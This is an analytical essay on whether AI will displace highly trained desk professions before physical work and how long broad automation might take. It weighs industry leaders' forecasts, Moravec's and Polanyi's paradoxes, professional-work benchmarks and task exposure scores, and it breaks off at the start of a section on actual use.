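# Will AI displace the highly trained professions first, and how long before broad automation follows?

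## The claim and the terms it uses

Many people expect artificial intelligence (AI) to take over the work of engineers, scientists, lawyers and writers before that of builders, cooks, cleaners and nurses. This expectation is fairly recent and comes mostly from large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text and can now write software, draft contracts and analyse data. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026 that models now write most of the software at those companies, when four years earlier they could hardly produce one sensible line of code.

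If the expectation is right, people with some of the longest educations will lose their jobs while others keep theirs, at least for a time. Anyone planning around this needs to know how long that will be. A forty-year-old engineer might sensibly retrain as an electrician if electricians have thirty more years of work, but would be wasting the effort if they have three.

### Two claims

The expectation combines two claims. The order claim is that AI will displace the highly trained professions before it displaces most physical workers. The interval claim is that broad automation, meaning machines doing most paid work of every kind, will follow after a short or at least predictable time.

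People often argue both that the professions will go first and that broad automation will soon follow, but either claim could be true without the other. Suppose AI takes over most engineering and legal work by 2035, but robots that can rewire an old house remain too clumsy or too expensive for another century. The professions would have gone first, but broad automation would not have followed soon. Or suppose clerks and drivers lose their jobs first, professionals follow some years later, and machines do nearly everything else within two more years. The interval would be short, although the professions did not go first. It could even be zero if a single system became able to do both engineers' and plumbers' work in the same year.

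### Terms

A task is one kind of work within a job, such as reviewing a contract or drawing blood, and most jobs combine several tasks. A highly trained profession is one that usually requires a degree or years of specialised practice. Desk work is work that a person can do entirely through a computer, while physical work requires a body at a particular place. Both desk work and physical work can require a lot of training or very little.

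Automation means a machine doing a task that a person did before. Augmentation means a person doing a task better or faster with a machine's help. Displacement is a fall in the number of people employed in an occupation because automation leads employers to dismiss workers or hire fewer of them. Many of an occupation's tasks can therefore be automated without any displacement. A lawyer who lets a program draft a contract and then corrects the draft has automated one task and augmented the job as a whole.

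Farming went through all of these stages, and Amodei's January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* uses it to explain how one leads to the next. Better ploughs made farmers more productive. Threshing machines and seed drills then did whole tasks by themselves, but the farmer's remaining work became more valuable, and wages and perhaps even the number of farmers kept rising. Farm employment collapsed only when combine harvesters and tractors did almost everything. About 90% of Americans lived on farms 250 years ago, compared with a low single-digit percentage today.

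Broad automation is the state in which machines do most of the paid work that exists at the time, including physical work and new kinds of jobs. The definition has to include new jobs because machines took over most of the work of 1776 in the United States long ago, yet most people still have jobs, in work that hardly existed then. This makes broad automation a much stronger condition than machines being able to do most of what people did in 2026, and it could arrive much later.

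Some occupations and firms are hard to classify under these terms. For example, a law firm with a hundred lawyers might lose ten a year to retirement and normally hire ten graduates. If software takes over the document review those graduates used to do, the firm might hire none and employ ninety lawyers a year later without dismissing anyone. This counts as displacement if the software is the reason (a shortage of clients could have the same effect) and if other firms don't hire the ten graduates instead, since displacement concerns a whole occupation. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), an article built on an interview with Amodei, predicts that employers will stop opening new posts, then stop refilling vacant ones, and only then replace the people they have. It also quotes Aneesh Raman, an executive at LinkedIn, on the first-year associates "who once cut their teeth on document review".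 A count of dismissals would miss most of this displacement, which is why the recent fall in junior hiring gets so much attention.

A surgeon has many years of training and works by hand on patients. AI may write the surgeon's notes and read the scans well before any machine operates unaided, so the surgeon loses a few tasks, does others faster, and probably keeps the job. If AI masters desk work first, then, it will not displace all the highly trained professions at the same time. Patent lawyers will lose their jobs early, while surgeons may keep theirs as long as plumbers do.

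A data-entry clerk works entirely at a desk but needs little training. Suppose AI displaces the clerk first, the engineer next and the roofer much later. That would contradict the strict claim that the highly trained go first, but it would fit a looser version, that professionals go before most physical workers. The looser version is more useful to test, but it puts more weight on whether a job is done at a desk than on how much training it requires. One official projection also suggests that desk work matters. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath*, mentions that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics projects slower growth through 2034 for data-entry workers, customer support staff and technical writers. Those jobs require quite different amounts of training, but people do all of them at a computer.

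### The argument in five premises

The case for both claims comes down to five premises.

1. AI masters desk work before physical work.
2. The highly trained professions consist largely of desk work.
3. Once AI does those tasks, employers need fewer professionals.
4. The progress that automates professional work goes on to automate the rest.
5. Forecasters can estimate how long this takes.

The order claim follows from premises 1 to 3 only if we also assume that nothing else displaces physical workers earlier. That is not guaranteed. Amodei points out that machines already do much of the physical labour in manufacturing, and he expects them to do the driving soon. If lorry drivers and junior lawyers lost their jobs in the same few years, that would fit premise 1 only loosely.

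Premise 2 is mostly a question of what share of an occupation's tasks AI could do or speed up. Researchers estimate this share with exposure scores, which will differ between a patent lawyer and a surgeon.

Premise 3 differs from the others because it concerns employers and customers as well as machines. If AI does 90% of a job and a person works full-time on the remaining 10%, that person produces ten times as much as before. Nobody loses a job if customers want ten times as much, but if they want only twice as much, the employer needs a fifth of the staff. If AI does 99% of the job, demand has to grow a hundredfold to keep everyone employed, and if AI does all of it, more demand creates no work for people. So someone can accept that AI will do nearly all of a lawyer's tasks and still deny, without contradiction, that there will be fewer lawyers.

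Amodei replies that AI is unusually good at closing gaps in what it can do. When earlier machines left part of a job undone, people moved into that part and did it for decades. AI companies measure where each model falls short, collect examples of those tasks and train the next model on them, often within months. If that holds for most work, the comfortable stage when AI does 90% of a job and people do the rest will be short. It may not hold where the law requires a person's signature or a client wants to talk to a human.

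The interval claim rests on premises 4 and 5. In support of premise 4, Amodei suggests that sufficiently powerful AI could speed up the development of robots and then control them. He writes that moving into physical jobs "may buy some time", but worries that it won't buy much. This is a reason to expect the interval to end, but it doesn't provide the estimate of its length that premise 5 needs. Machines may well take over roofing eventually, but nobody today can tell whether that will take three years or fifty. Forecasters also measure from and to different events, so two of their numbers may not describe the same interval.

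### Other orders that people have proposed

In 2022, OpenAI introduced the image generator DALL-E 2, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote a blog post about what it might mean for jobs. According to a report in The Decoder at the time, Altman recalled that a decade earlier people had expected AI to reach manual jobs first, then thinking jobs, and creative jobs last, if at all. He wrote that things now seemed to be going "in the opposite order".

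Taken literally, the reversed order puts illustrators ahead of engineers and both ahead of builders. It agrees with the order claim that builders come later, but it doesn't rank jobs by training. Altman's remark is better evidence against the old forecast than for the new one, because he was generalising from one product that makes pictures, and in the same post he called it "very difficult" to predict the effects of AI.

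Amodei's January essay gives a different kind of ordering, by ability. He writes that in many kinds of task AI seems to start at the level of weak human performers and climb "the ability ladder" towards the best. Anthropic's models have gone from the level of a mediocre programmer to that of a strong one and then a very strong one, and he sees the same progression beginning in white-collar work generally. The ladder covers only cognitive work. It places weak programmers below excellent ones but doesn't include cleaners, so it isn't a forecast that cleaners will lose their jobs before lawyers. In his view, people who lose a job because a machine has their particular skill can retrain, but those who lose it because machines have overtaken their general ability have no obvious place to go. He fears that they could form an "underclass" of the unemployed and very badly paid.

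This is compatible with desk work going first. If both are true, simple desk work goes early, expert desk work later and most physical work last. But beginners aren't necessarily less able. A first-year associate may well be cleverer than a partner but be given document review because of inexperience. If firms hire fewer juniors, that supports a prediction about entry-level jobs, but it is weak evidence that automation moves up a ladder of ability.

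### What industry leaders predicted, and what they took back

In the best-known dated prediction, Amodei told Axios in May 2025 that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years, or between May 2026 and May 2030. Retellings have inflated the prediction. *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are both walking back their AI jobs apocalypse prophecies* (Rogelberg, 2026) omits "entry-level" and reports that he forecast the loss of 50% of white-collar jobs, which is a far larger claim. Amodei repeated the original version in January 2026 and explained why the range was so wide. He suspected that AI would be technically capable of most or all jobs in much less than five years, and allowed the extra time for companies to adopt it. He added that AI was probably not yet displacing jobs.

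Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, went further in February 2026. In a Financial Times interview quoted in The Decoder's *Microsoft AI CEO*, he expected "human-level performance on most, if not all, professional tasks". He predicted that most of the computer work of lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing people would be "fully automated" within 12 to 18 months, or between February and August 2027. Fortune (2026) summed this up as eighteen months until law and business graduates are out of luck. However, Suleyman was talking about tasks, and a conclusion about graduates also requires premise 3.

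Both Altman and Amodei softened their tone in May 2026. Altman told a banking conference in Sydney that OpenAI had been "roughly right" about the technology since 2022 but "pretty wrong" about its social and economic effects, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Altman Says AI Unlikely to Lead to 'Jobs Apocalypse'* (2026). He had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level white-collar jobs by then and was "delighted to be wrong". As part of his explanation, he said he had let an AI answer his messages but went back to writing some of them himself because people care about dealing with people. One executive's experience is weak evidence about a whole labour market, and Altman did say that the risk might still materialise. He gave up premise 3, at least on the schedule he had imagined, but not his claims about what AI can do.

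Amodei's change is less clear. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, reports that Amodei invoked the Jevons paradox at a briefing in New York. The paradox is named after the nineteenth-century economist who noticed that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal. Amodei said that if AI does 90% of a job, people spread out over the remaining 10% and become ten times as productive. He also mentioned Amdahl's law, the computing principle that a system's slowest part limits its speed, which implies that the tasks that still need a person would limit the pace. But he warned that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies and might still cause "big disruption".

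Amodei had already made the 90% argument in his January essay, although Fortune's reporters treated it as a reversal. In the essay, it describes the middle stage of farming's history, before the collapse, and Amodei wrote that he would bet "pretty strongly" against AI repeating farming's benign outcome, in which workers moved on to other jobs. In June, this time without giving a date, he saw a "decent possibility" of "significant enduring job loss", and explained in a footnote that the pace of AI may overwhelm Jevons-type adjustments. Anthropic's *A policy framework for AI's impact on work* (2026), published the same month, is vaguer still, saying that some displacement may be intrinsic to the technology, "though we cannot say how much". The company's proposals cover several outcomes, which range on its *Policy on the AI Exponential* page from a "10% scenario" to unprecedented unemployment.

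The companies' motives don't settle which version to believe. Rogelberg notes that both were reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public, which is a reason to sound reassuring. But critics had dismissed the original warnings as hype for the product, so the alarming version was commercially useful too.

Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, has since made a different forecast. Lichtenberg reports that in July 2026 McCrory found no significant effect of AI on the US labour market so far, apart from weaker hiring of young people in jobs exposed to AI, and did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year. His forecast runs to July 2027 and Amodei's to May 2030, so both could still be right.

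## Why AI masters desk work before physical work

Premise 1, that AI masters desk work before physical work, fits what has happened so far. Language models write software and draft contracts, while no machine can walk into an unfamiliar house and repair the pipes. But this order could simply reflect where companies spent their money, in which case robots might catch up within a few years. To expect the same order in future, we need a reason why physical work is harder for machines.

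People have proposed four explanations for why AI masters desk work before physical work. Natural selection had far longer to improve human movement than human reasoning. People can't put much of their practical knowledge into words. Text and code are abundant as training material, while records of touch and movement are scarce. And computers can easily check some kinds of work, which lets AI practise them. These explanations overlap but don't all predict the same order of automation, and some could stop applying much sooner than others.

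### Moravec's paradox

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was "comparatively easy" to make computers play checkers or pass intelligence tests like an adult, and "difficult or impossible" to give them a one-year-old's skills of perception and mobility. People now call this Moravec's paradox. Narayanan (2026), in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, rejects the idea but gives a good example of it. For a robot built to beat a grandmaster at chess, physically moving the pieces is harder than choosing the moves.

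Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and those that did it badly tended to die young. He estimated that abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, so natural selection has hardly begun to improve it. We find walking easier than algebra because we inherit an excellent system for walking but not for algebra.

In *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, an essay for the research institute Epoch AI, Erdil (2024) points out that age can't be the whole explanation, because basic communication is also very old, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. Erdil therefore adds a second condition, that doing the task better must have helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. An animal gains little from communicating well if the rest of its species communicates badly, so selection for communication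 stayed weak until human culture took off. Seeing and moving meet both conditions, and mathematics meets neither.

### Comparing the brain with a computer

Erdil then looks for the brain's advantage over machines. The brain has about 100 trillion (10¹⁴) connections between neurons, and each fires between 1 and 100 times a second. If one firing is roughly equivalent to one multiplication and one addition in an artificial network, the brain performs between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁶ operations a second, about as many as one H100, a chip widely used for AI. Thirty years is roughly a billion (10⁹) seconds, so a thirty-year-old has learned everything they know with 10²³ to 10²⁵ operations.

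Erdil (2025) writes in *What AI can currently do is not the story* that the largest AI models passed 10²⁴ training operations around 2023, and that for most tasks developers can supply as much data as a person takes in over a lifetime. So machines no longer lack the computation or, mostly, the data. If they still can't do a plumber's work, the brain must have a better way of learning it.

Our genes can't store a skill like picking up a cup. Storing one byte for each connection in the brain would take 100 terabytes, more than 100,000 times what the human genome holds. The genome has room only for the brain's general layout, some instincts and a method of learning. Children therefore have to learn to pick up a cup, but they use a learning method that natural selection had been improving since long before humans existed. Selection has done little to help us learn algebra, so a machine with a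 worse learning method and far more data can overtake us at it.

Erdil calls this picture speculative, and it relies on a guess that a connection does about one multiplication and addition each time it fires. If it does much more, machines may still be short of computation, and we couldn't conclude that their learning methods are the problem.

In December 2024 he used the picture to forecast that AI would early on automate abstract reasoning in mathematics and science, software engineering, art that needs no manual skill or human author (novels, music, digital images), and the parts of senior management that people can do remotely. He expected the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons to be automated later. He predicted that managers would become more productive rather than fewer, because there are legal and social reasons to keep a person in charge and AI has little data on management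 to learn from.

Erdil doesn't expect teachers and pharmacists to be as protected from automation as plumbers. They usually work in person, but he doesn't think their jobs demand complex perception or dexterity. His forecast therefore separates dexterous work from all other work, which isn't quite the same as separating physical work from desk work.

Erdil also suggests a rough test for other tasks, which is to compare the best people with the typical person after equal training. A wide gap suggests machines will succeed early, while the gap will be small if natural selection has already pushed everybody close to the limit. One mathematician could easily be ten times as productive as another for genetic reasons, but nobody's metabolism is ten times as efficient as anybody else's.

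Readers disputed this in comments on a copy of Erdil's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. One objected that walking and talking seem easy only because we have forgotten the years we spent learning them, and that hardly anyone could match an Olympic gymnast however hard they trained. Another replied that walking and running are ancient skills, but gymnastics isn't. The fastest marathon takes about two hours, and an ordinary thirty-year-old could walk the distance in about nine. An ordinary person given 4.5 times as long to think as a top chess player would still lose. This is a fair defence of the test, but it makes the test hard to apply to jobs, because somebody has to decide whether soldering a pipe is more like walking or gymnastics.

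### Polanyi's paradox

The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell". You can pick out a friend's face in a crowd but couldn't describe it well enough for a stranger to do the same. In 2014 the economist David Autor named this Polanyi's paradox and used it to explain how computers had changed employment. Programmers had to spell out every step, so computers took over work that people could reduce to rules, such as routine office administration and repetitive production. People kept the professional work that needs judgement and persuasion, and the manual work that needs sight and adaptability.

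On this account, clerks lose their jobs first, while lawyers and cleaners both keep theirs. This conflicts with the claim that AI will displace the highly trained professions first.

Polanyi's paradox also applied only as long as programmers had to write the rules. Erdil's 2025 essay criticises an influential 2013 study by Frey and Osborne, who estimated how easily computers could take over various jobs and assumed that a programmer would have to specify each procedure. Machine learning soon made that assumption obsolete, because a network can learn from examples what nobody can explain. The paradox can't account for why AI has learned to write a persuasive paragraph but not to fix a tap, since both depend on unspoken knowledge.

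### Training data and cheap checking

The availability of examples can explain why AI masters desk work before physical work. A writer's unspoken knowledge shapes the text they produce, and the internet holds billions of paragraphs. Programmers have put enormous amounts of code on GitHub, a code-sharing website. A plumber's knowledge lies partly in how hard to turn a wrench and how a thread feels just before it slips, which almost nobody records. Video shows the plumber's hands but not the forces involved. A company that wants such data mostly has to pay people to produce it, one movement at a time.

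Scarce data would matter less if machines learned as efficiently as people do. An apprentice plumber doesn't need to see a million leaking taps to learn to fix one. Erdil combines the data and evolutionary explanations into one rule: AI should reach human level first on tasks where it has the largest data advantage over people and the smallest disadvantage in how it learns. The two obstacles could last for very different lengths of time, because nobody can change what evolution did, but a company could start collecting more data next year by putting sensors in ten thousand pairs of work gloves.

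Inexpensive checking matters because of reinforcement learning, a method in which a program attempts a task, receives a score and adjusts itself to make high-scoring attempts more likely. It may need millions of attempts, so scoring each one has to be quick and cost almost nothing. This is possible in chess, where the rules determine who won, in programming, where programmers can write tests that code must pass, and in mathematics, where a computer can check every step of a proof written in a formal language.

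AI could write millions of legal arguments, Narayanan notes, but unlike with code, it can't get immediate and accurate feedback on which ones are good. If ease of checking is what matters, AI should master some professions, such as programming, before others, such as law. Under the evolutionary and data explanations, AI should master legal reasoning early too, because it is a recent human skill with plenty of text to learn from. Comparing how quickly AI improves at law and at programming is therefore a better test of these theories than another comparison between programmers and plumbers.

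An AI learning plumbing by trial and error would get clearer feedback than one learning to write legal arguments, because a pressure test shows whether a joint leaks. But each attempt uses real pipe and takes several minutes, and a bad one can flood a kitchen. Practising in simulation would avoid these problems if simulated pipes behaved enough like real ones.

### The explanations applied to five tasks

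The table shows when each explanation would lead us to expect AI to master a task, relative to the others.

| Task | Evolution | Rules people can state | Training data | Cheap checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Early: a recent skill | Early for legal moves, late for judgement | Early: programs can play each other endlessly | Early: the rules settle who won |
| Research mathematics | Early: a recent skill | Late: nobody can say how to find a proof | Middling: research papers are few compared with ordinary text | Early, if the proof is in a formal language |
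| Driving | Late: it depends on vision | Late: traffic law covers little of it | Fairly early: cars can record every journey | Middling: errors are obvious but dangerous |
| Plumbing | Late: it depends on sight and touch | Late | Late: few records of touch | Middling: leaks are obvious but tests are slow |
| Running an office project | Mixed: planning is recent, reading people is old | Late | Mixed: emails survive, conversations often don't | Late: results take months and have many causes |

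AI mastered chess first, but nearly everyone would now have predicted that, so it does little to help us choose between the explanations. Driving and research mathematics are a better test. Waymo, a self-driving car company, started testing on public roads more than 15 years ago, and Narayanan writes that self-driving cars are already much safer than human drivers. They were carrying paying passengers well before AI began proving theorems that professional mathematicians had tried and failed to prove. The evolutionary explanation predicts the opposite order. The data explanation does better, although driving is also unusually easy physical work, because the machine has to see and judge but only has to turn a wheel and press two pedals.

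Running an office project is desk work, but the results are hard to check. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested AI on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, including graphic design and planning research projects, and held it to the standard they expect of people. The best models in October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, had an average score of 65%. In an earlier attempt by a colleague, AI had failed every task. Hong (2026) then tested six models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, including the two newer ones in the title, and none met the standard for an employee. A model that scores 65% won't necessarily save an employer two-thirds of a salary, because somebody still has to find and fix its mistakes.

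None of the explanations predicts that jobs will be automated in order of training length. Most people learn to drive in weeks or months, a plumber's apprenticeship takes years, and a research mathematician may study for a decade. If longer training meant earlier automation, plumbing would be automated before driving, and if it meant later automation, mathematics would be the safest of the five jobs. Surgeons and mathematicians both train for many years, but Erdil puts them at opposite ends of his forecast. The theories base their predictions on how old a skill is, whether people can state its rules, what records it leaves and how easily a computer can check it, all of which are at best loosely related to years at university.

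### The objection that the paradox is hindsight

Narayanan's main complaint is that nobody has tested Moravec's paradox. A proper test would take a sample of tasks, rate how hard each one is for people and for machines, and plot the results. AI researchers instead discuss the tasks that interest them, ignoring thousands that are easy for both people and machines, such as measuring how bright an image is or playing noughts and crosses. They also say little about tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting hit songs or share prices. Without these two groups, the remaining tasks will seem to show that whatever is hard for people is easy for machines, even if there is no such relationship overall.

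Narayanan also doubts the evolutionary explanation. Moravec had in mind 1970s programs that worked out how to stack blocks, which failed outside narrow worlds with fixed rules. Reasoning about real situations requires common sense, which may depend on the same ancient machinery as seeing and moving. If so, there may be no separate skill of abstract reasoning for AI to master early. The paradox has also failed before. Recognising objects in pictures was a standard example of a task that is hard for machines until AI's performance improved sharply around 2012. Narayanan thinks the paradox gives "false comfort" to people who count on robotics staying difficult.

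One reply is that premise 1 requires only a difference between paid desk work and paid physical work, not a paradox that holds for every conceivable task. Employers choose which tasks to pay for without considering what AI researchers find interesting. This answers part of the objection, but some selection remains because machines took over many of the easy paid tasks long ago.

Erdil's forecast is a better reply because he made it in advance. Two years later, AI has advanced a great deal in software and mathematics but has hardly affected plumbers' work. Narayanan wrote in January 2026 that AI reasoning good enough to replace experts in open-ended fields such as scientific research was "still very much unsolved", but that claim quickly became outdated, at least in mathematics. However, language models could already write code and do some mathematics in December 2024, so a forecaster who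 knew nothing about evolution would have produced a similar list by extending the trend. The record since then supports the order Moravec described much more than it supports his explanation.

### How well AI does professional work now

Premise 1 requires AI to master desk work, not just to do it better than physical work. Tests built from real jobs suggest that AI is improving fast but is still well short of mastery.

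The Remote Labor Index, created by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, has 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video animation, web development and data analysis. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, they represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work worth over $140,000. Half the projects took a person longer than 11.5 hours, according to *AI打工大排行* (2026) by the Chinese outlet 新智元. An AI agent, a model that uses software to work through many steps, gets the client's brief and files. Human judges then compare its work with the professional's and decide whether a client would accept it.

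When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports mid-2026 success rates of 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% (about 38 of the 240 projects) for Claude Fable 5. All three models are older than the ones Hong tested in November. Some of the improvement may come from the set-up, because the testers now give agents better tools and add a second agent that criticises the first one's drafts. Fable 5 also had up to $150 to spend on each project, compared with $50 for the other two. The average project was worth about $600, so AI is still much cheaper where it succeeds.

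Projects that took people longer were no harder for the agents. The agents need only minutes for some coding and digital art projects that would take a person hours, yet they can't transcribe music or playtest a real-time video game, which a skilled person does quickly. Both tasks are desk work, but they require close listening or watching. If Moravec was right about perception, some desk jobs should be hard to automate for the same reason plumbing is.

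The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing its human judges with an AI judge. The AI judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times as many as the human judges did. For one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. A judge could notice this only by opening the model in the right software, a kind of work that AI agents are bad at. High scores from AI judges therefore deserve some suspicion.

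In GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work, experts compare AI's work with a professional's in occupations from the largest sectors of the US economy. OpenAI reported no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra, one of its recent flagship models, according to an October 2026 EconoTimes report on the model's test scores. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, criticize GDPval for choosing fields by their share of the economy, because AI's impact is so uneven. Their own test, GDPx, has 206 tasks from eleven fields where they expect AI to be most valuable, including law, finance, biology and chip design. In early November 2026, the best model scored 12% (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026, *GDPx*).

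Models can score 12% on GDPx and 65% on Epoch AI's tasks because the two tests were built differently. Kan and colleagues aimed to write a test at the limit of what models can do, while Epoch AI used its staff's regular work and gave credit for each part that a model got right. Neither percentage is an estimate of how much professional work AI can do.

In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers of AI's performance on more than 6,000 tasks from a US government database of occupations. AI mostly improved gradually across the board, with little sign of it suddenly mastering one narrow group of tasks after another. This suggests that within desk work, we shouldn't expect AI to master the professions one by one. The sample contains only text-based tasks that a language model can attempt, so it can't show whether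 physical work comes later.

The most detailed record from a single workplace is OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, which estimates how often agents complete tasks from the company's own researchers without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) cautions that researchers also changed what they handed over during those months, so some of the gain may reflect better delegation. Longer tasks were harder in OpenAI's data, unlike in the Remote Labor Index. The Center for AI Safety had noted that length predicts difficulty fairly well in coding but not across remote work in general.

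Success also depended heavily on the kind of task. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives estimated success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs (watching for problems while a new model learns) and 25% for writing the code that serves finished models to users. None of the four explanations would have predicted so large a gap. Code is abundant and tests can check it, which is why Erdil put software engineering near the front of his list. The explanations may be precise enough to predict that AI will master programming before plumbing, but too coarse to rank the tasks within one profession.

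The researchers OpenAI interviewed still criticised the agents' judgement and complained of "AI slop". They credited people with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed, but said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

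## Measuring which occupations AI could affect

Premise 2 is that the highly trained professions consist largely of desk work. Economists test this premise with exposure scores, which estimate what share of an occupation's tasks AI could do or speed up.

The tasks usually come from O\*NET, a database in which the US Department of Labor describes what people do in roughly a thousand occupations. For example, acute care nurses set up and monitor ventilators, and online merchants email customers to confirm their orders. It's easy to guess which of these two a language model could speed up, but researchers need a rule to classify almost 20,000 tasks.

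### How to build an exposure score

*GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) introduced the rule that many later studies have borrowed. It counts a task as exposed if a language model would let a person finish it in half the time or less, with no loss of quality. Human raters and GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, separately sorted tasks into three groups. A task is directly exposed if a chatbot alone would halve the time. It is exposed with added software if a chatbot alone wouldn't halve the time but someone could build a program around it that would, such as one that searches a law firm's files. All other tasks are unexposed.

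Suppose an occupation has ten equally important tasks. Three are directly exposed, four are exposed only with added software, and three aren't exposed at all. Eloundou and colleagues would give this occupation three different scores:

- α counts only direct exposure: 3/10 = 0.3.
- β gives half credit for tasks that need added software: (3 + ½ × 4)/10 = 0.5.
- ζ gives full credit for them: (3 + 4)/10 = 0.7.

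Even for the same jobs and the same AI, the totals depend heavily on how much credit the score gives for software that may not exist yet. In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) used GPT-4's ratings from 2023 to count Americans in occupations scoring above 0.5. They got 5.5 million with no credit for added software, 36.2 million with half credit and 74.1 million with full credit. The right number depends on the purpose of the score, so more data wouldn't tell us which to use. Someone worried about layoffs this year should give less credit for future software than someone choosing a degree.

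A score of 0.7 also doesn't mean AI does 70% of the job. If the ten tasks take equally long and AI halves the time for the seven exposed ones, the worker saves 35% of the day. The saving could be larger, because half is the minimum for a task to count as exposed, but the score doesn't measure how much larger.

β also depends on how tasks are weighted. O\*NET marks some tasks as core and others as supplemental, and Eloundou and colleagues usually count core tasks double. If the three unexposed tasks in the example are core and the other seven are supplemental, β falls from 0.5 to 5/13, or about 0.38.

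### Do the professions score high?

They mostly do. O\*NET groups occupations by how much preparation they require, and Eloundou and colleagues report β for each group:

| Preparation | Example occupations | Average β (human raters) | Workers in occupations with β above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 months | Dishwashers, floor sanders | 0.06 | 0% |
| 3–12 months | Customer service representatives, bank tellers | 0.16 | 6.1% |
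| 1–2 years | Electricians, medical assistants | 0.26 | 10.6% |
| 2–4 years | Graphic designers, database administrators | 0.47 | 34.5% |
| More than 4 years | Lawyers, pharmacists | 0.43 | 26.5% |

Exposure rises with training but dips slightly at the top. Long training doesn't itself cause exposure. Apprentices may train for years, but mostly in physical work, and the occupations they enter have an average exposure of only 0.04, lower than that of jobs that take under three months to learn.

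The professions also differ a lot. Mouchel and colleagues had seven newer language models rate the tasks again, using recent news and research about what AI can do. The score for paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86, while the score for general paediatricians fell from 0.48 to 0.05. Part of this shift comes from adjusting the scores to better match how people use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, which they often use for office work. Without the adjustment, the best-paid fifth of workers still average 0.49 and the worst-paid fifth 0.13. So premise 2 holds fairly well for law, finance and computing but badly for much of medicine.

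These ratings are judgements, and the original human raters knew language models much better than they knew most of the occupations. The raters and GPT-4 put only about two-thirds of the work into the same group, although their averages for whole occupations were much closer. The models of early 2023 were also far weaker than today's. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) rescored all 19,265 tasks for current models and found a correlation of 0.80 with the 2023 scores among cognitive occupations (1 would be a perfect match), so the ranking of desk jobs has changed much less than the models have.

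### Why an earlier study ranked jobs the other way round

A decade before Eloundou and colleagues, Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, concluded that low-paid workers were most at risk and professionals least. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they labelled 70 occupations they felt sure about as either fully automatable or not. They then fitted a statistical model relating these labels to nine O\*NET ratings of things they expected to be hard to automate, including finger dexterity, work in cramped spaces, originality, negotiation and caring for others. They used the model to estimate the probability of automation for 702 occupations.

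Frey and Osborne estimated that about 47% of US employment was in occupations with a probability above 0.7 of being automatable, and they thought machines might be able to take over these occupations in "perhaps a decade or two". They wrote that they did not attempt to estimate how many jobs employers would actually automate, but the figure became famous as a forecast that half of all jobs would disappear.

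Frey and Osborne suggested that drivers, office clerks and factory workers would be displaced first. Repair work would follow gradually as robots became more dexterous, and jobs that demand creativity or social skill would go last. They therefore rated paralegals at high risk and lawyers at low risk, and considered scientists and engineers safe because their work requires originality. If these predictions had been right, an engineer worried about automation would have had no reason to retrain as an electrician. The estimated risk also fell steeply as pay and education rose.

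"The Future of Employment" (2013) argued that creative work would resist automation because nobody could state what makes an idea valuable clearly enough to program it. Jobs built on persuasion also looked safe, because chatbots were still failing to pass for people in an annual competition. Both arguments were sensible at the time, but language models have since weakened them.

But better technology is only part of the explanation. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (Steele and Cruz, 2026) compares seven exposure measures, including one of its own. Exposure falls as salaries rise in Frey and Osborne's measure, shows no relationship with salary in one from 2018, and rises with salary in all those published since 2020. It rises most steeply in a measure that Felten and colleagues published in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. They asked 2,000 people which human abilities ten kinds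 of AI could help with. The ten kinds included translation, reading comprehension and strategy games, so lawyers and teachers would naturally rank as highly exposed.

Frey and Osborne asked whether machines could do a whole job, whereas Eloundou and colleagues asked whether AI could speed up single tasks. A lawyer's job could therefore have a low probability of full automation in the first study and a high exposure score in the second, and both could be correct.

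Most of the newer scores also leave out robots, which matters more for the question of whether highly trained professions will be displaced first. A language model can't mop a floor, so a cleaner's score would stay close to zero even if an excellent cleaning robot went on sale next year. These scores show that language models affect lawyers more than cleaners, but they can't show which job machines will take over first. Webb's 2020 measure, which compares job descriptions with AI patents, gives more weight to hardware. It rates physical jobs as highly exposed and ranks wastewater treatment operators highest.

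### From possible use to actual use

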